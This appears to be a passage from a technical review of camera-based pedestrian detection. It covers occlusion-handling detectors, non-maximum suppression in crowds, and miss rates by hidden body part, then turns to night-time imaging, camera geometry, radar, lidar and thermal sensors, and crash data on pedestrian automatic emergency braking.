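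Pang and colleagues expect that a detector trained only on the visible parts of people would find more partly hidden people but also raise many false alarms. That is plausible, because more things in a street resemble a head and shoulders than a whole person.

Their own detector, MGAN, keeps the full-body box and adds a small branch that predicts the probability that each of the 49 cells shows part of the person. MGAN then multiplies the features in each cell by that probability, so features in a cell showing a car bonnet, with a probability of 0.1, keep a tenth of their strength. The branch learns from the boxes around the visible part of each person that CityPersons and Caltech already provide. Training also gives more weight to people who are more hidden.

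MGAN scored 39.4 on CityPersons pedestrians who are 20–65% visible. Zhou and Yuan's detector from *Bi-box Regression for Pedestrian Detection and Occlusion Estimation* had scored 44.2 with the same backbone, image size and kind of labels. The two detectors differ in other ways, so the attention map may not account for all of the 4.8-point improvement. When Onyenweaku and colleagues added a different attention module to a small YOLOv8 model, its average precision on the hard KITTI cases fell by 5.5 points. That result comes from a single training run, but it shows that attention to visible regions doesn't always help.

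OR-CNN, the part-based detector that Zhang, Wen and colleagues introduced in *Occlusion-aware R-CNN*, splits each proposed box into five body parts and predicts how visible each one is. It multiplies each part's features by its predicted visibility and adds the results to the features of the whole box. This lowered the LAMR on heavily occluded CityPersons pedestrians from 54.5 to 53.0. In the same experiments, enlarging the images by a factor of 1.3 lowered the unmodified detector's LAMR from 59.4 to 54.5. A mostly hidden person has few visible pixels, so extra resolution can matter more than a better way of combining parts, though the detector then has to process about 70% more pixels.

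One-stage detectors don't crop features for each proposal, so they need a different version of the idea. In *Improving Occlusion and Hard Negative Handling for Single-Stage Pedestrian Detectors*, Noh, Lee and colleagues divide each box into six rows and three columns and train the detector to predict which of the 18 cells the person fills. They turn these predictions into a part score, and the final score is the geometric mean of the part score and the original confidence. In one of their examples, a partly hidden person has a confidence of 0.70 and a part score of 0.95, which gives a final score of √(0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.82.

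They tried two part scores, one that takes the strongest cell and one that learns 45 weighted patterns of cells. These are the LAMRs on heavily occluded people:

| Detector | Caltech, original | Caltech, strongest cell | Caltech, learned patterns | CityPersons, original | CityPersons, with part score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeDet+ | 63.7 | 56.6 | 59.9 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| YOLOv2 | 57.6 | 53.9 | 57.0 | 52.5 | 52.0 |
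| SSD | 53.8 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| DSSD | 44.1 | 44.8 | 44.1 | 51.9 | 49.5 |

On Caltech, the weakest detector gained seven points and the strongest gained nothing, possibly because better detectors already extract much of what the part score adds. The strongest-cell version did better there than the learned patterns for three of the four detectors, presumably because it needs only one clearly visible body part. But the method also raises the scores of some things that aren't people. In one case, a vertical object's score rose from 0.49 to 0.66.

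### Placing feet that the camera can't see

Detecting a man partly hidden behind a car's bonnet counts only if the detector's box matches his whole body, so the detector has to estimate where his feet are. Zhou and Yuan traced part of the difficulty to how detectors learn.

Standard training treats a proposed box as a correct example of a person if its IoU with the person's full box is at least 0.5. The man's full box is 100 pixels tall, but only the top 55 rows show him. A box of the same size placed 33 pixels too low has an IoU of 67/133, just over 0.5, so it counts as correct. It covers only 22 of his 55 visible rows and contains mostly car, so training on such boxes teaches the network to classify car bonnets as people.

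Zhou and Yuan therefore also required each example to cover at least half of the person's visible part. On heavily occluded people, this lowered the LAMR from 49.4 to 46.1 on Caltech and from 48.9 to 47.3 on CityPersons. Requiring 90% coverage gave 50.6 on Caltech, worse than no requirement, because too few examples remained.

The detector predicts two boxes for each person, one around the full body and one around the visible part. The full-body and visible-part branches score each proposal separately, and the detector adds their raw scores. If the full-body branch gives a person a probability of 0.4 and the visible-part branch gives 0.8, the odds are 2 to 3 and 4 to 1. Adding the raw scores multiplies the odds, which gives 8 to 3, or a probability of 0.73.

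This only helps if the branches differ. Most people in the training examples are largely visible, so their two boxes are nearly the same and the branches would tend to learn the same thing. Zhou and Yuan prevented this by training the visible-part branch to shrink its box to a small spot whenever the proposal contains no pedestrian. The complete detector scored 43.9 on Caltech and 44.9 on CityPersons. Better training examples account for 3.3 points of the 5.5-point improvement on Caltech and 1.6 of the 4.0 on CityPersons, and the second box accounts for the rest.

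Badly sized boxes probably cause only a minority of the misses in current detectors. Onyenweaku and colleagues compared the heights of YOLOv8x's boxes with the labelled heights in KITTI and found a median ratio of 0.99 to 1.00 at every occlusion level. Among largely occluded people, 15% of the boxes were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% among visible people. A box that is 10% too short still passes the IoU test easily. However, the comparison includes only detections that matched a label, so it would have excluded a box that covered only the visible 40% of a person and counted it as a miss.

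When Cascade R-CNN misses pedestrians on EuroCity at stricter confidence thresholds, it has also usually placed a good enough box but scored it too low. With no threshold, it leaves only 1.2% of pedestrians without a matching box, though some matches may be lucky because the detector then outputs many boxes.

### When one person hides another

Suppose a woman stands in front of a man who appears the same size in the image, and his box is 10 pixels to the right of hers. Each box is 100 pixels tall and 41 wide, so their IoU is about 0.6, like that of the misplaced box in the earlier example. The detector places both boxes correctly and scores hers 0.95 and his 0.80.

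NMS starts with the highest-scoring box and deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit. With a limit of 0.5, it keeps the woman's box and deletes the man's. Lowering the confidence threshold doesn't restore his box, because NMS deleted it for overlapping hers. Raising the NMS limit to 0.7 keeps his box, but it also keeps a spare box on the woman that overlaps her best one by 0.65, which counts as a false positive.

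If we treat the woman as a solid rectangle, only a 10-pixel strip of the man is visible, or 24% of his box. When two people of equal size stand side by side, an IoU above 0.5 means less than a third of the one behind is visible. NMS should therefore rarely delete a correctly placed box for someone in the reasonable subset, where people are at least 65% visible.

But detectors often misplace boxes in crowds. Wang, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Repulsion Loss* (2017) that two overlapping pedestrians have similar features, so the box for one tends to drift towards the other. The drift increases the overlap between the boxes, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the one that drifted. In the CityPersons validation images, 48.8% of pedestrians overlap another with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.1, and 26.4% with an IoU above 0.3.

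Wang and colleagues counted the misses of a Faster R-CNN detector on the reasonable subset. About 60% were people who were at least 10% occluded, and other pedestrians overlapped about 60% of those. Of the 810 occluded people in the subset, 479 (59%) were in crowds, so at moderate settings the detector missed occluded people in crowds at about the same rate as people behind objects. When the threshold was loosened until false positives rose from 100 to 500, the crowd share of the occluded misses rose from 61% to 69%. The looser threshold recovered a larger share of the missed people behind objects than of those behind other people, as expected if NMS had deleted many detections of people in crowds.

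Their remedy changes the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The usual loss only pulls each predicted box towards its own person. Wang and colleagues add two terms that push:

$$L = L_{\text{attract}} + \alpha L_{\text{neighbour}} + \beta L_{\text{boxes}}$$

The neighbour term penalises a predicted box for covering someone else. If $x$ is the share of the neighbour's true box that it covers, the penalty in its steepest form is $-\ln(1-x)$, which is 0.22 when the box covers 20% of the neighbour and 0.92 when it covers 60%. The term uses this share instead of the IoU because a box could lower its IoU by growing. The last term penalises overlap between boxes predicted for different people, so that fewer pairs exceed the NMS limit. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts.

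Zhang, Wen and colleagues instead use an "aggregation loss", which makes all the boxes proposed for one person cluster tightly around that person, so fewer of them land between neighbours. This loss alone lowered OR-CNN's baseline from 54.5 to 52.6 on heavily occluded CityPersons pedestrians, and adding the part-based pooling lowered it to 51.3.

Methods designed for crowds have no clear advantage on the heavy-occlusion subset as a whole. OR-CNN's unmodified baseline scored 54.5 on it, slightly better than the 55.3 that Zhang, Wen and colleagues list for repulsion loss at the same image size, although the backbones differ. In the scores that Feifel and colleagues collected, repulsion loss and NOH-NMS, a modified form of NMS, both score nearly four points worse than CSP on heavy occlusion, although all three score about the same on the reasonable subset. The heavy-occlusion subset also includes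 people behind cars and walls, and neither a repulsion term nor a better NMS rule will help detect them.

Another version of NMS, R²NMS, compares the overlap between visible boxes instead of full ones. In the example, the man's visible box is the narrow strip beside the woman, so it doesn't overlap hers and R²NMS keeps both detections. Two boxes on the woman would still overlap, so it can remove the duplicate. R²NMS requires a detector that predicts visible boxes, as Zhou and Yuan's does.

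*DensePed-Lite* changes the scores NMS uses to rank boxes. When only a head is visible, a detector can give a box a high score for containing a person even though the position of the box's edges is very uncertain. NMS may then keep this badly placed box and delete a better one. DensePed-Lite lowers a box's score when the predicted positions of its edges are widely spread. On CityPersons, this raised average precision from 59.6% to 61.3%, but those figures combine visible and hidden people.

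Some newer detectors, built on transformers (networks that relate every part of an image to every other part), do not need NMS. Their training matches each labelled person to exactly one prediction, so they learn to give duplicates low scores. *CrowdQuery* (2025) notes that these detectors still had difficulty in crowds, and that some researchers have since put a form of NMS back into them.

*Order Matters* (2026) measured how adding NMS affects such detectors on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded photographs. NMS with a limit of 0.7 lowered average precision by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while limits of 0.8 or 0.9 typically raised it by 0.1 or 0.2. A decoder that makes competing predictions suppress one another inside the network raised average precision by 0.8 to 1.1 points. These changes are small, so duplicate removal is probably no longer the main obstacle for this type of detector in a crowd.

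### Training images that leave hidden people out

According to Pang and colleagues, about 70% of the pedestrians in CityPersons are at least partly hidden, but many research teams remove the most hidden ones before training. Wang and colleagues trained only on the "reasonable" subset, in which nobody is more than 35% occluded, as did Zhang, Wen and colleagues. Both teams then tested their detectors on people far more hidden than any in the training examples. Zhou and Yuan's training set included people up to 70% occluded.

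Training a detector on someone who is 80% hidden may do more harm than good, because most of the full-body box shows something else and an annotator has guessed its edges. But if the person is left out and the training software marks their area as "ignore", the network learns nothing from it. If the software treats the area as background, the network learns to reject people who look like that.

Training on larger and more varied image collections has produced the biggest measured gains, and no change to boxes, parts or losses has matched them in a controlled comparison. In Hasan and colleagues' comparison, outside data cut Cascade R-CNN's LAMR on heavily occluded people by 9 points on CityPersons and by almost 30 on Caltech. The extra images also improved detection of clearly visible people, so their benefit isn't specific to occlusion.

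Synthetic occlusion is an easier way to add partly hidden people to the training data. GridMask blanks out a regular grid of squares in the training images, and Hide-and-Seek blanks out random patches. Onyenweaku and colleagues trained YOLOv8x with several such methods. GridMask raised average precision on the hard KITTI cases by 4.1 points, while Hide-and-Seek lowered it by 0.4 points on CityPersons. On the street images from Lagos, the KITTI-trained detector scored 41.5% with GridMask and 44.8% without it, although the GridMask runs varied by about five points.

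Onyenweaku and colleagues blanked out parts of an image only when more than half of the person stayed visible, so their method added no training examples of mostly hidden people. Blank squares also don't look like the cars and other objects that hide people in a street, so a detector can learn from them to cope with missing information, but not to separate a person from those objects.

### Hidden legs and hidden heads

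Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared hidden and visible joints to find out which parts of the body matter most for detection. They used 194,909 pedestrians in 34,720 images from EuroCity Persons Dense Pose, a version of the EuroCity data in which annotators marked 17 joints and facial points on each person and recorded whether each point was visible.

Five of the eight detectors tested were designed for pedestrians: Cascade R-CNN, F2DNet, CSP, ALFNet and MGAN. The other three were versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector from 2025 that uses attention. Two were trained only on COCO, and the third was trained further on CityPersons. The table gives miss rates at four confidence thresholds and, for the 0.25 threshold, the extra misses when the left ankle is hidden.

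| Detector | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Extra misses, left ankle hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 10.8% | 8.1% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 6.4 points |
| F2DNet | 39.5% | 20.1% | 11.4% | 3.6% | 11.7 points |
| YOLOv12-X | 51.3% | 27.5% | 18.9% | 5.5% | 32.9 points |
| YOLOv12-S | 62.0% | 31.3% | 19.8% | 5.9% | 32.7 points |
| YOLOv12-S, further trained | 56.8% | 33.6% | 22.9% | 3.4% | 20.9 points |
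| CSP | 52.2% | 35.8% | 25.1% | 12.6% | 16.8 points |
| ALFNet | 60.6% | 43.9% | 34.1% | 7.2% | 28.7 points |
| MGAN | 47.0% | 44.4% | 41.9% | 15.1% | 31.8 points |

Across the eight detectors, at a threshold of 0.25, a hidden hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points. A hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist raised it by 12.2 points, and a hidden eye, ear or nose by 4.7 points.

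Khoshkdahan and colleagues give people behind vehicles as the typical case of hidden legs. A parked car usually covers an adult's legs and leaves the head and shoulders in view. Early detection would be most useful when someone is about to step out between two cars, but the cars then hide the person's legs, which impairs detection more than hiding other body parts.

That person is also likely to appear side-on, because they are walking across the car's path. On average, detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front, and 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. They also missed people with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people with bent or separated legs, which may affect pedestrians who stop at the edge of the road before crossing. All these differences kept the same direction when the team tested only people taller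 than 110 pixels, which means small, distant pedestrians don't explain them.

For the two YOLOv12 models trained only on COCO, part of the leg effect may come from COCO's box format. COCO's boxes enclose only the visible part of an object, while EuroCity's enclose the whole person. If a car hides someone's legs, a COCO-style box covers roughly half of the EuroCity box and may fail the IoU test even though the detector found the person. Hidden eyes or wrists barely change the size of the box. Further training on CityPersons, which uses full-body boxes, reduced the extra misses for a hidden ankle from 32.7 to 20.9 points, although the model's overall miss rate at that threshold rose. ALFNet and MGAN were trained on full-body boxes and still showed large effects, so the box format can't fully explain the leg effect.

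The small effect of a hidden head, 4.7 points, may be an underestimate for heads that are actually covered, for example by a road sign. A facial point counts as hidden even when only the person's own head blocks it, so the "hidden eyes" group includes everyone who faces away from the camera. Detectors find people seen from behind most reliably, so this group contains many easy cases.

The decline that Gilroy and colleagues found, whether or not the head was visible, gives this result limited support. Detectors can still miss someone whose head is visible if the body is hidden. But a decline in both groups doesn't mean that heads are useless to a detector. Testing that would require comparing people with equal levels of occlusion, one group with the head visible and the other with it hidden.

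*PedHunter* (2019) describes a detector that learns to mark each person's head as an extra task during training. Its developers expect the features learned this way to help it detect people even when their heads aren't visible in the test image.

Cascade R-CNN misses 5.6% of people at a threshold of 0.25, compared with 34.1% for ALFNet, and its recall drops the least when a joint is hidden. Its broad pre-training probably helps, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues don't name the datasets used. Hasan and colleagues had trained versions of this detector on EuroCity. If EuroCity was one of those datasets, the pre-training would have included some of the test images.

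Confidence scores also aren't comparable across detectors. MGAN's miss rate hardly changes between thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, while F2DNet's more than triples. A threshold of 0.25 can therefore be strict for one detector and lenient for another, and the study doesn't report the false-alarm counts that would show which. Cascade R-CNN also has a lower miss rate than ALFNet when no threshold is applied (1.2% versus 7.2%), so its advantage is probably real, but the size of the gap at 0.25 is uncertain.

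MGAN has the highest miss rate of the eight detectors, at 0.25, and one of the largest ankle effects, although its designers built it to handle occlusion. Its gains on CityPersons evidently didn't carry over to EuroCity at these settings.

### Transformers, language models and video

Few results for the newest kinds of detector separate people by occlusion level. The YOLOv12 results are among the most detailed, and they show no evidence that attention has removed the problem. About 39% of the marked points in the dataset are hidden. If that share also holds for the left ankle, YOLOv12-X misses about 6% of people whose left ankle is visible and about 39% of those whose left ankle is hidden.

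*DensePed-Lite* gives only overall results for transformers. RT-DETR, a transformer designed to run in real time, had a recall of 53.4% on CityPersons. YOLOv11s, with less than half as many parameters, had 54.1%, and the much older Faster R-CNN had 51.4%. Most people in CityPersons are partly hidden, so one would expect a larger difference if transformers detected such people far better.

Vision-language models learn from images and text. In principle, they could use the rest of the scene to recognise a partly hidden person, for example by treating shoulders above a parked car as a likely pedestrian. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys several such detectors, including VLPD, which uses language to make better use of context in crowded scenes. The closest available result by occlusion level is for Luo and colleagues' detector, which uses CLIP,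 a model trained on images and captions. It did no better on heavy occlusion than Cascade R-CNN did in 2022 without such a model, though the two results may cover different visibility ranges.

Video could help by combining weak evidence from several frames or by carrying an earlier detection forward while a person is briefly hidden. In *GateTrace*, linking detections over time still left more than half of the least visible crossings unregistered. Tracking needs at least one good detection to start from, and there may be none for someone who has been behind a van the whole time.

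### What a lower threshold recovers, and what it costs

Detectors already draw a box around many of the people they miss but score it below the threshold, so the quickest remedy is to lower the threshold. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues lowered YOLOv12-X's from 0.5 to 0.25, its miss rate fell from 27.5% to 18.9%, so it found almost 17,000 more of the 194,909 people. With the same assumption about the share of hidden ankles, the change recovers about 12 in every hundred people whose left ankle is hidden, compared with about 6 in every hundred whose left ankle is visible.

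The number of false alarms for each extra person found rises quickly. On the invented curve used earlier to explain the LAMR, raising the false positives from 0.1 to 0.32 per image lowers the miss rate from 34% to 24%. If 100 images contain 200 people, that finds 20 more of them and adds 22 false alarms, about one for each person. Raising the false positives from 0.32 to 1 per image finds another 14 people and adds 68 false alarms, almost five for each person. The SSD detectors in Gilroy and colleagues' benchmark, which produced a very large number of false alarms, are a real example of the high-false-positive end of such a curve.

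An automatic braking system can ignore boxes that lie outside the car's path or vanish after a frame or two, so false braking is much rarer than false positives. But this filtering works best on random errors. A post that resembles a person in one frame will probably resemble one in the next, and the same is true of the vertical objects that Noh and colleagues' part score promoted. Hard braking for a post can cause a rear-end collision, and drivers may switch off a system that does it often.

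Measuring that downside requires testing the whole car. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a test for models that plan a car's movement from camera images. Each test scene has one pedestrian hidden by one vehicle, and is paired with a matched control. The test measures how much extra the car brakes after the pedestrian appears, and whether it drives on once the way is clear. A model that brakes for everything would do badly on the second measure.

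A better way to recover hidden people is to reject the background more reliably, because the detector can then use a lower threshold without exceeding the same false-alarm limit. Noh and colleagues added a second check, meant to reject posts and trees, that averages evidence from several layers of the network. On CityPersons, this check improved the heavy-occlusion scores of all four of their detectors by 1.1 to 5.3 points, and it helped three of them more than the part score did. On Caltech, however, it made YOLOv2's heavy-occlusion score six points worse.

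Similarly, *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) reports that its method for removing false positives lowered miss rates more on CityPersons and CUHK-Occ, another dataset of occluded pedestrians, than on the less crowded Caltech images.

A system could also lower its threshold only where an obstacle stands in front of the person. Onyenweaku and colleagues can recognise many of these cases by estimating each person's distance in two ways. One estimate uses the height of the detection box, which normally spans the whole body. The other uses a depth network to measure the distance to the nearest surface inside the box, which is often the obstacle. The two estimates were 20.8 and 13.6 metres for one hidden pedestrian in KITTI, and 10.5 and 10.7 metres for a visible one.

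The method correctly ranks a heavily occluded pedestrian against a fully visible one about 91% of the time, and 87% of the time among the detections with the lowest confidence, where a second look would be most useful. Gilroy and colleagues have suggested using occlusion in a similar way, to decide how much weight a car should give its cameras relative to its other sensors. The depth network takes about six seconds per image on a laptop processor, so a car would need much faster hardware or a smaller network. The method also needs a box to start from, so it can't help when the detector proposes no box for a person.

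## Darkness, distance and small size

A detector may miss a pedestrian who stands in full view on an unlit road. The camera may receive too little light from her, her coat may look like the hedge behind her, or she may be only 30 pixels tall in the image. These problems often occur together, because a distant person at night is both dim and small in the image.

### What the camera receives at night

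A headlight beam spreads out as it travels, so the light that reaches a person falls roughly with the square of the distance. In the same part of the beam, someone 60 metres away gets a ninth of the light that reaches someone at 20 metres. The more distant person also covers a ninth as many pixels, so the camera collects 1/81 as much light from them in total.

The number of photons that a pixel collects varies randomly by about its own square root, and this variation is called noise. Suppose that at 20 metres each pixel on a pedestrian's coat collects 900 photons, and the background just behind her reflects 20% less light. The difference is 180 photons and the noise is about 30, so the coat stands out clearly. At 60 metres the coat gives 100 photons per pixel, so the difference is 20 and the noise is 10. Turning up the camera's gain brightens the noise along with the coat. A longer exposure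 collects more light but blurs anyone who moves. In images as sharp as those in CityPersons, a person walking across the road 20 metres away moves about five pixels in a thirtieth of a second.

Manufacturers aim the cut-off of low beams slightly downwards so that the lights don't dazzle oncoming drivers. The beams therefore light a distant person's shoes and shins before the chest and head, so the camera may capture only the legs.

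Glare reduces contrast by adding light. If a dark coat has a brightness of 10 units and the wall behind it 20, the coat is 50% darker. Light from oncoming headlights or a low sun can scatter inside the lens. If this adds 80 units to both, the coat is at 90 and the wall at 100, so the coat is only 10% darker. Fog and spray also add scattered light, and they block some of the light from the person. Raindrops on the windscreen blur parts of the view, and a wet road reflects lamps as bright streaks.

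Darkness also affects the labels used to score detectors, because annotators can't mark people whom the camera barely recorded. If annotators label 70 of the 100 people near a dark road, and the detector finds 56 of those 70 and none of the others, its measured recall is 80%, but it found only 56% of the people there. A benchmark can therefore make the gap between day and night recall look smaller than it is.

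### From metres to pixels

A camera projects a person onto its sensor through a lens. The person's height and distance form one triangle, the image height and focal length form a smaller one, and the two triangles have the same shape. This gives

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where $h$ is the person's height in pixels, $H$ is their real height, $Z$ is their distance and $f$ is the focal length expressed in pixels. The distances given earlier for 1.8-metre adults imply a focal length of about 1,000 pixels for the Caltech camera and about 2,320 for the CityPersons one. For that adult and a child 1.1 metres tall, a typical height at about five years old, the formula gives:

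| Camera | Adult at 20 m | Child at 20 m | Adult at 60 m | Child at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 90 pixels | 55 pixels | 30 pixels | 18 pixels |
| CityPersons | 209 pixels | 128 pixels | 70 pixels | 43 pixels |

At any given distance, the child is 61% as tall in the image as the adult and, assuming the same proportions, covers about 37% as many pixels. On the Caltech camera, the reasonable subset's 50-pixel minimum height therefore excludes the adult beyond 36 metres and the child beyond 22 metres, a distance a car covers in 1.4 seconds at 55 km/h.

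Small people are hard to detect partly because most networks shrink the image as they process it. If one cell of the network's feature grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, the child at 60 metres in the CityPersons images is less than three cells tall and about one cell wide. That leaves little room to represent legs, arms and a head separately. Many detectors use finer grids for small objects, but these can't restore detail the camera didn't record.

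The scoring rule also allows less error for people who appear small in the image. A box of the right size fails the usual IoU test if it is off to one side by more than a third of its width. That allows an error of about 28 pixels for the adult at 20 metres in the CityPersons images, but only 2 or 3 pixels for the child at 60 metres in the Caltech images. Some of the small people recorded as missed were therefore located accurately enough for a car to brake for them.

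A longer focal length makes pedestrians larger in the image but narrows the view. A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide has a focal length of about 1,660 pixels if it covers 60 degrees, and about 550 if it covers 120. An adult 60 metres away is about 50 pixels tall in the narrower view and 17 in the wider one. The wider view is more likely to include a child about to step off the kerb close to the car, which is one reason to fit several cameras.

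Even large detector comparisons can leave out the people who appear smallest in the image. Khoshkdahan and colleagues set a 60-pixel minimum, which would exclude the child beyond 43 metres and the adult beyond 70 with a camera like the one used for CityPersons. Their miss rates therefore don't cover a child much more than 43 metres away.

### How much range darkness costs

Track tests show the effect of light more directly than street images do, because the same dummy crosses the same road by day and by night. In *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,894 such trials with 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. They estimated that the average system could brake in time to avoid the dummy at speeds below 67 km/h by day and at night with high beams, but only below 49 km/h at night with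 low beams.

High beams brought night performance close to daytime performance, so the main problem was probably too little light on the dummy. As speed rose, warnings and braking came later with low beams, but their timing hardly changed with high beams.

Stopping from 67 km/h takes between 1.4 and 1.9 times the distance needed from 49 km/h, depending on how much of that distance the car covers before the brakes act. The average system therefore seems to lose between a quarter and a half of its working range with low beams. These tests measure the whole car, so the results reflect delays in tracking and braking as well as missed detections.

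More recent cars do better at night than older ones, although not consistently. AAA, the American motoring association, drove a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3 at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road. *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection Effective Rates Rising* (AAA, 2025) reports that the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night tests, up from 0% in tests of other cars in 2019. Four cars are too few to represent a market, but so large a rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

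AAA also dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear. By day, the cars avoided it 95% of the time. At night, the clothing helped some cars but made others fail to detect the dummy at all. These failures may occur because the reflective strips send so much headlight back to the camera that they appear as isolated bright bands with a dark body between them. High-visibility clothing can evidently prevent a detector trained on few examples of it from recognising the wearer, even though it makes the wearer obvious to drivers.

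### Radar, lidar and thermal cameras

Radar, lidar and thermal cameras don't depend on headlights. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, lidar does the same with laser pulses, and a thermal camera records the heat that people and objects give off.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested eight small SUVs in full darkness and reported the results in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). Only the Volkswagen Taos, which used radar alone, did essentially as well in darkness as by day, but it was the worst of the eight by day. The other seven did worse in darkness, dropping on average from the top rating to the middle one with high beams and to the lowest with low beams.

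Cars that combined radar with a camera had mixed results. The two best cars at night, the Toyota C-HR and Ford Bronco Sport, had both sensors. So did the Honda CR-V, Volvo XC40 and Hyundai Venue, which did about as well as two cars with cameras only. Each car came from a different manufacturer, so differences in software could hide a real benefit from radar. Better headlights didn't reliably help either. The CR-V and XC40 had top-rated headlights and did worst with low beams, while the C-HR did best despite its poor headlights.

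Lidar measures distance as well in the dark as in daylight, but it gets fewer points from small or distant pedestrians, just as a camera gets fewer pixels. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and vertically, an adult 1.8 metres tall and half a metre wide reflects about 180 of them at 20 metres and about 20 at 60 metres. A child 1.1 metres tall and 30 centimetres wide reflects about seven at 60 metres. Seven points show that something is there, which may be enough reason to brake if they lie in the car's path, but they are hardly enough to tell a child from a bollard.

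Thermal cameras work best on cold nights, when people are much warmer than their surroundings. On a hot day the contrast can almost disappear. The cameras don't need visible light, but many have low resolution, which makes the problem of small pedestrians worse. One with an image 640 pixels wide and a 50-degree view has a focal length of about 690 pixels, so an adult at 60 metres is 21 pixels tall. Ordinary glass also blocks the heat radiation they record, so they can't be mounted behind the windscreen with the other cameras.

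### Crashes by lighting

We can use crash records to check whether the loss of range on test tracks matters on real roads. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars with and without pedestrian AEB, using models on which it was optional. Cars with the system had 25–27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29–30% fewer pedestrian crashes that caused injury.

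Cicchino had details of the lighting and the road for nearly 650 of the roughly 1,500 crashes. IIHS reports that pedestrian AEB reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial lighting at dawn, dusk or night. It made no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning.

These results fit the track tests. If the average system with low beams can avoid a pedestrian only below 49 km/h, it will rarely avoid one on a fast rural road with no street lights. Unlit roads are often fast, so some of the apparent effect of darkness may come from speed.

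The number of crashes on unlit roads must also have been small. If they made up 11% of the detailed cases, as they do in a larger American dataset, there were about 70. With equal numbers of equipped and unequipped cars, the 95% interval around a finding of no difference would include a reduction of about a third. The study is therefore good evidence that early systems had little effect on unlit roads, but weak evidence that they had none.

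Researchers who lack mileage data often compare pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system can't affect, usually being hit from behind. Cars that drive more should be hit from behind more often, with or without pedestrian AEB. If $A_1$ and $A_0$ are the numbers of cars with and without the system that hit a pedestrian, and $B_1$ and $B_0$ are the numbers hit from behind, the estimated reduction is

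$$E = 1 - \frac{A_1/A_0}{B_1/B_0}$$

*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) applied this formula to Swedish crashes from 2012 to 2022. In darkness, 166 cars with pedestrian AEB and 658 without it hit a pedestrian, while 283 with it and 932 without it were hit from behind. The formula gives a reduction of 17%, plus or minus 18 points, in darkness and 20%, plus or minus 12 points, in daylight.

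The Swedish figures therefore show no clear difference between day and night, and they are also consistent with the system having no effect at night. "Darkness" here includes roads with street lights, where Cicchino also found a benefit. An earlier analysis of Swedish crashes found no reduction in crashes in darkness, and USDOT's *Swedish Study Found Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems Reduced Crash Risk* (2024) gives that analysis's overall estimate as only 8%.

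Amin and colleagues found a larger reduction in rain, fog or snow (34%) than in good visibility (17%). Bad weather is unlikely to help a camera, and only 64 of the equipped cars hit a pedestrian in those conditions, so chance is a more likely explanation.

The largest dataset comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which American regulators and car manufacturers pool their records. In *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by 9%, with a 95% interval of 3–14%. The Swedish formula gives 26% when applied to the raw counts. Most of the difference comes from statistical adjustments, including one for newer cars crashing less often with or without the system. The Swedish formula includes no such adjustment, so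 its 20% may be too high.

PARTS found no difference in effectiveness between lighting conditions but warned that it might have had too few crashes to detect one. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) re-examined the question using 7,447 crashes that caused at least a possible injury. It compared the share of cars that had pedestrian AEB in those crashes with the share among cars hit from behind. The last column applies the same formula to those shares.

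| Lighting | Crashes | Equipped, frontal crashes | Equipped, hit from behind | Raw reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 4,161 | 26.5% | 32.4% | 25% |
| Dawn or dusk | 372 | 24.5% | 30.9% | 27% |
| Dark, street lights | 2,056 | 23.9% | 32.0% | 33% |
| Dark, no street lights | 804 | 22.4% | 28.9% | 29% |

The raw reductions are probably all too large, for the same reason as the raw 26% in the 2025 study. But if the bias is similar in every row, the rows can still be compared, and the reduction looks no smaller on unlit roads than in daylight. That conflicts with Cicchino's finding that the system prevented 32% of crashes by day and none on unlit roads, which should have produced a much lower figure in the last row.

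If the true daytime reduction is closer to 9%, however, the benefit could vanish on unlit roads, and 804 crashes would be too few to show it. The bias may also differ between rows. Newer cars are more likely to have AEB and tend to have better headlights, which would prevent some crashes on unlit roads even without AEB. The raw shares don't adjust for headlight quality, as Cicchino did. In the 2026 model, lighting wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.17), and PARTS estimated that it would need about 10,900 crashes for a pattern of this size to reach significance.

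A newer study by the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) matched about 12 million General Motors vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 to police records. It found that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal pedestrian crashes with injuries by 35%. The study adjusted for lighting to keep differences in night driving from distorting the result, but a single overall figure can't show whether the benefit was smaller in the dark.

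Pedestrian AEB clearly prevents crashes by day and on lit roads. Its benefit on unlit roads is uncertain, but is probably larger for recent cars than for the 2017–2020 models in Cicchino's study. Track tests of newer systems support this, but only at moderate speeds.

### Children, older people and skin tone

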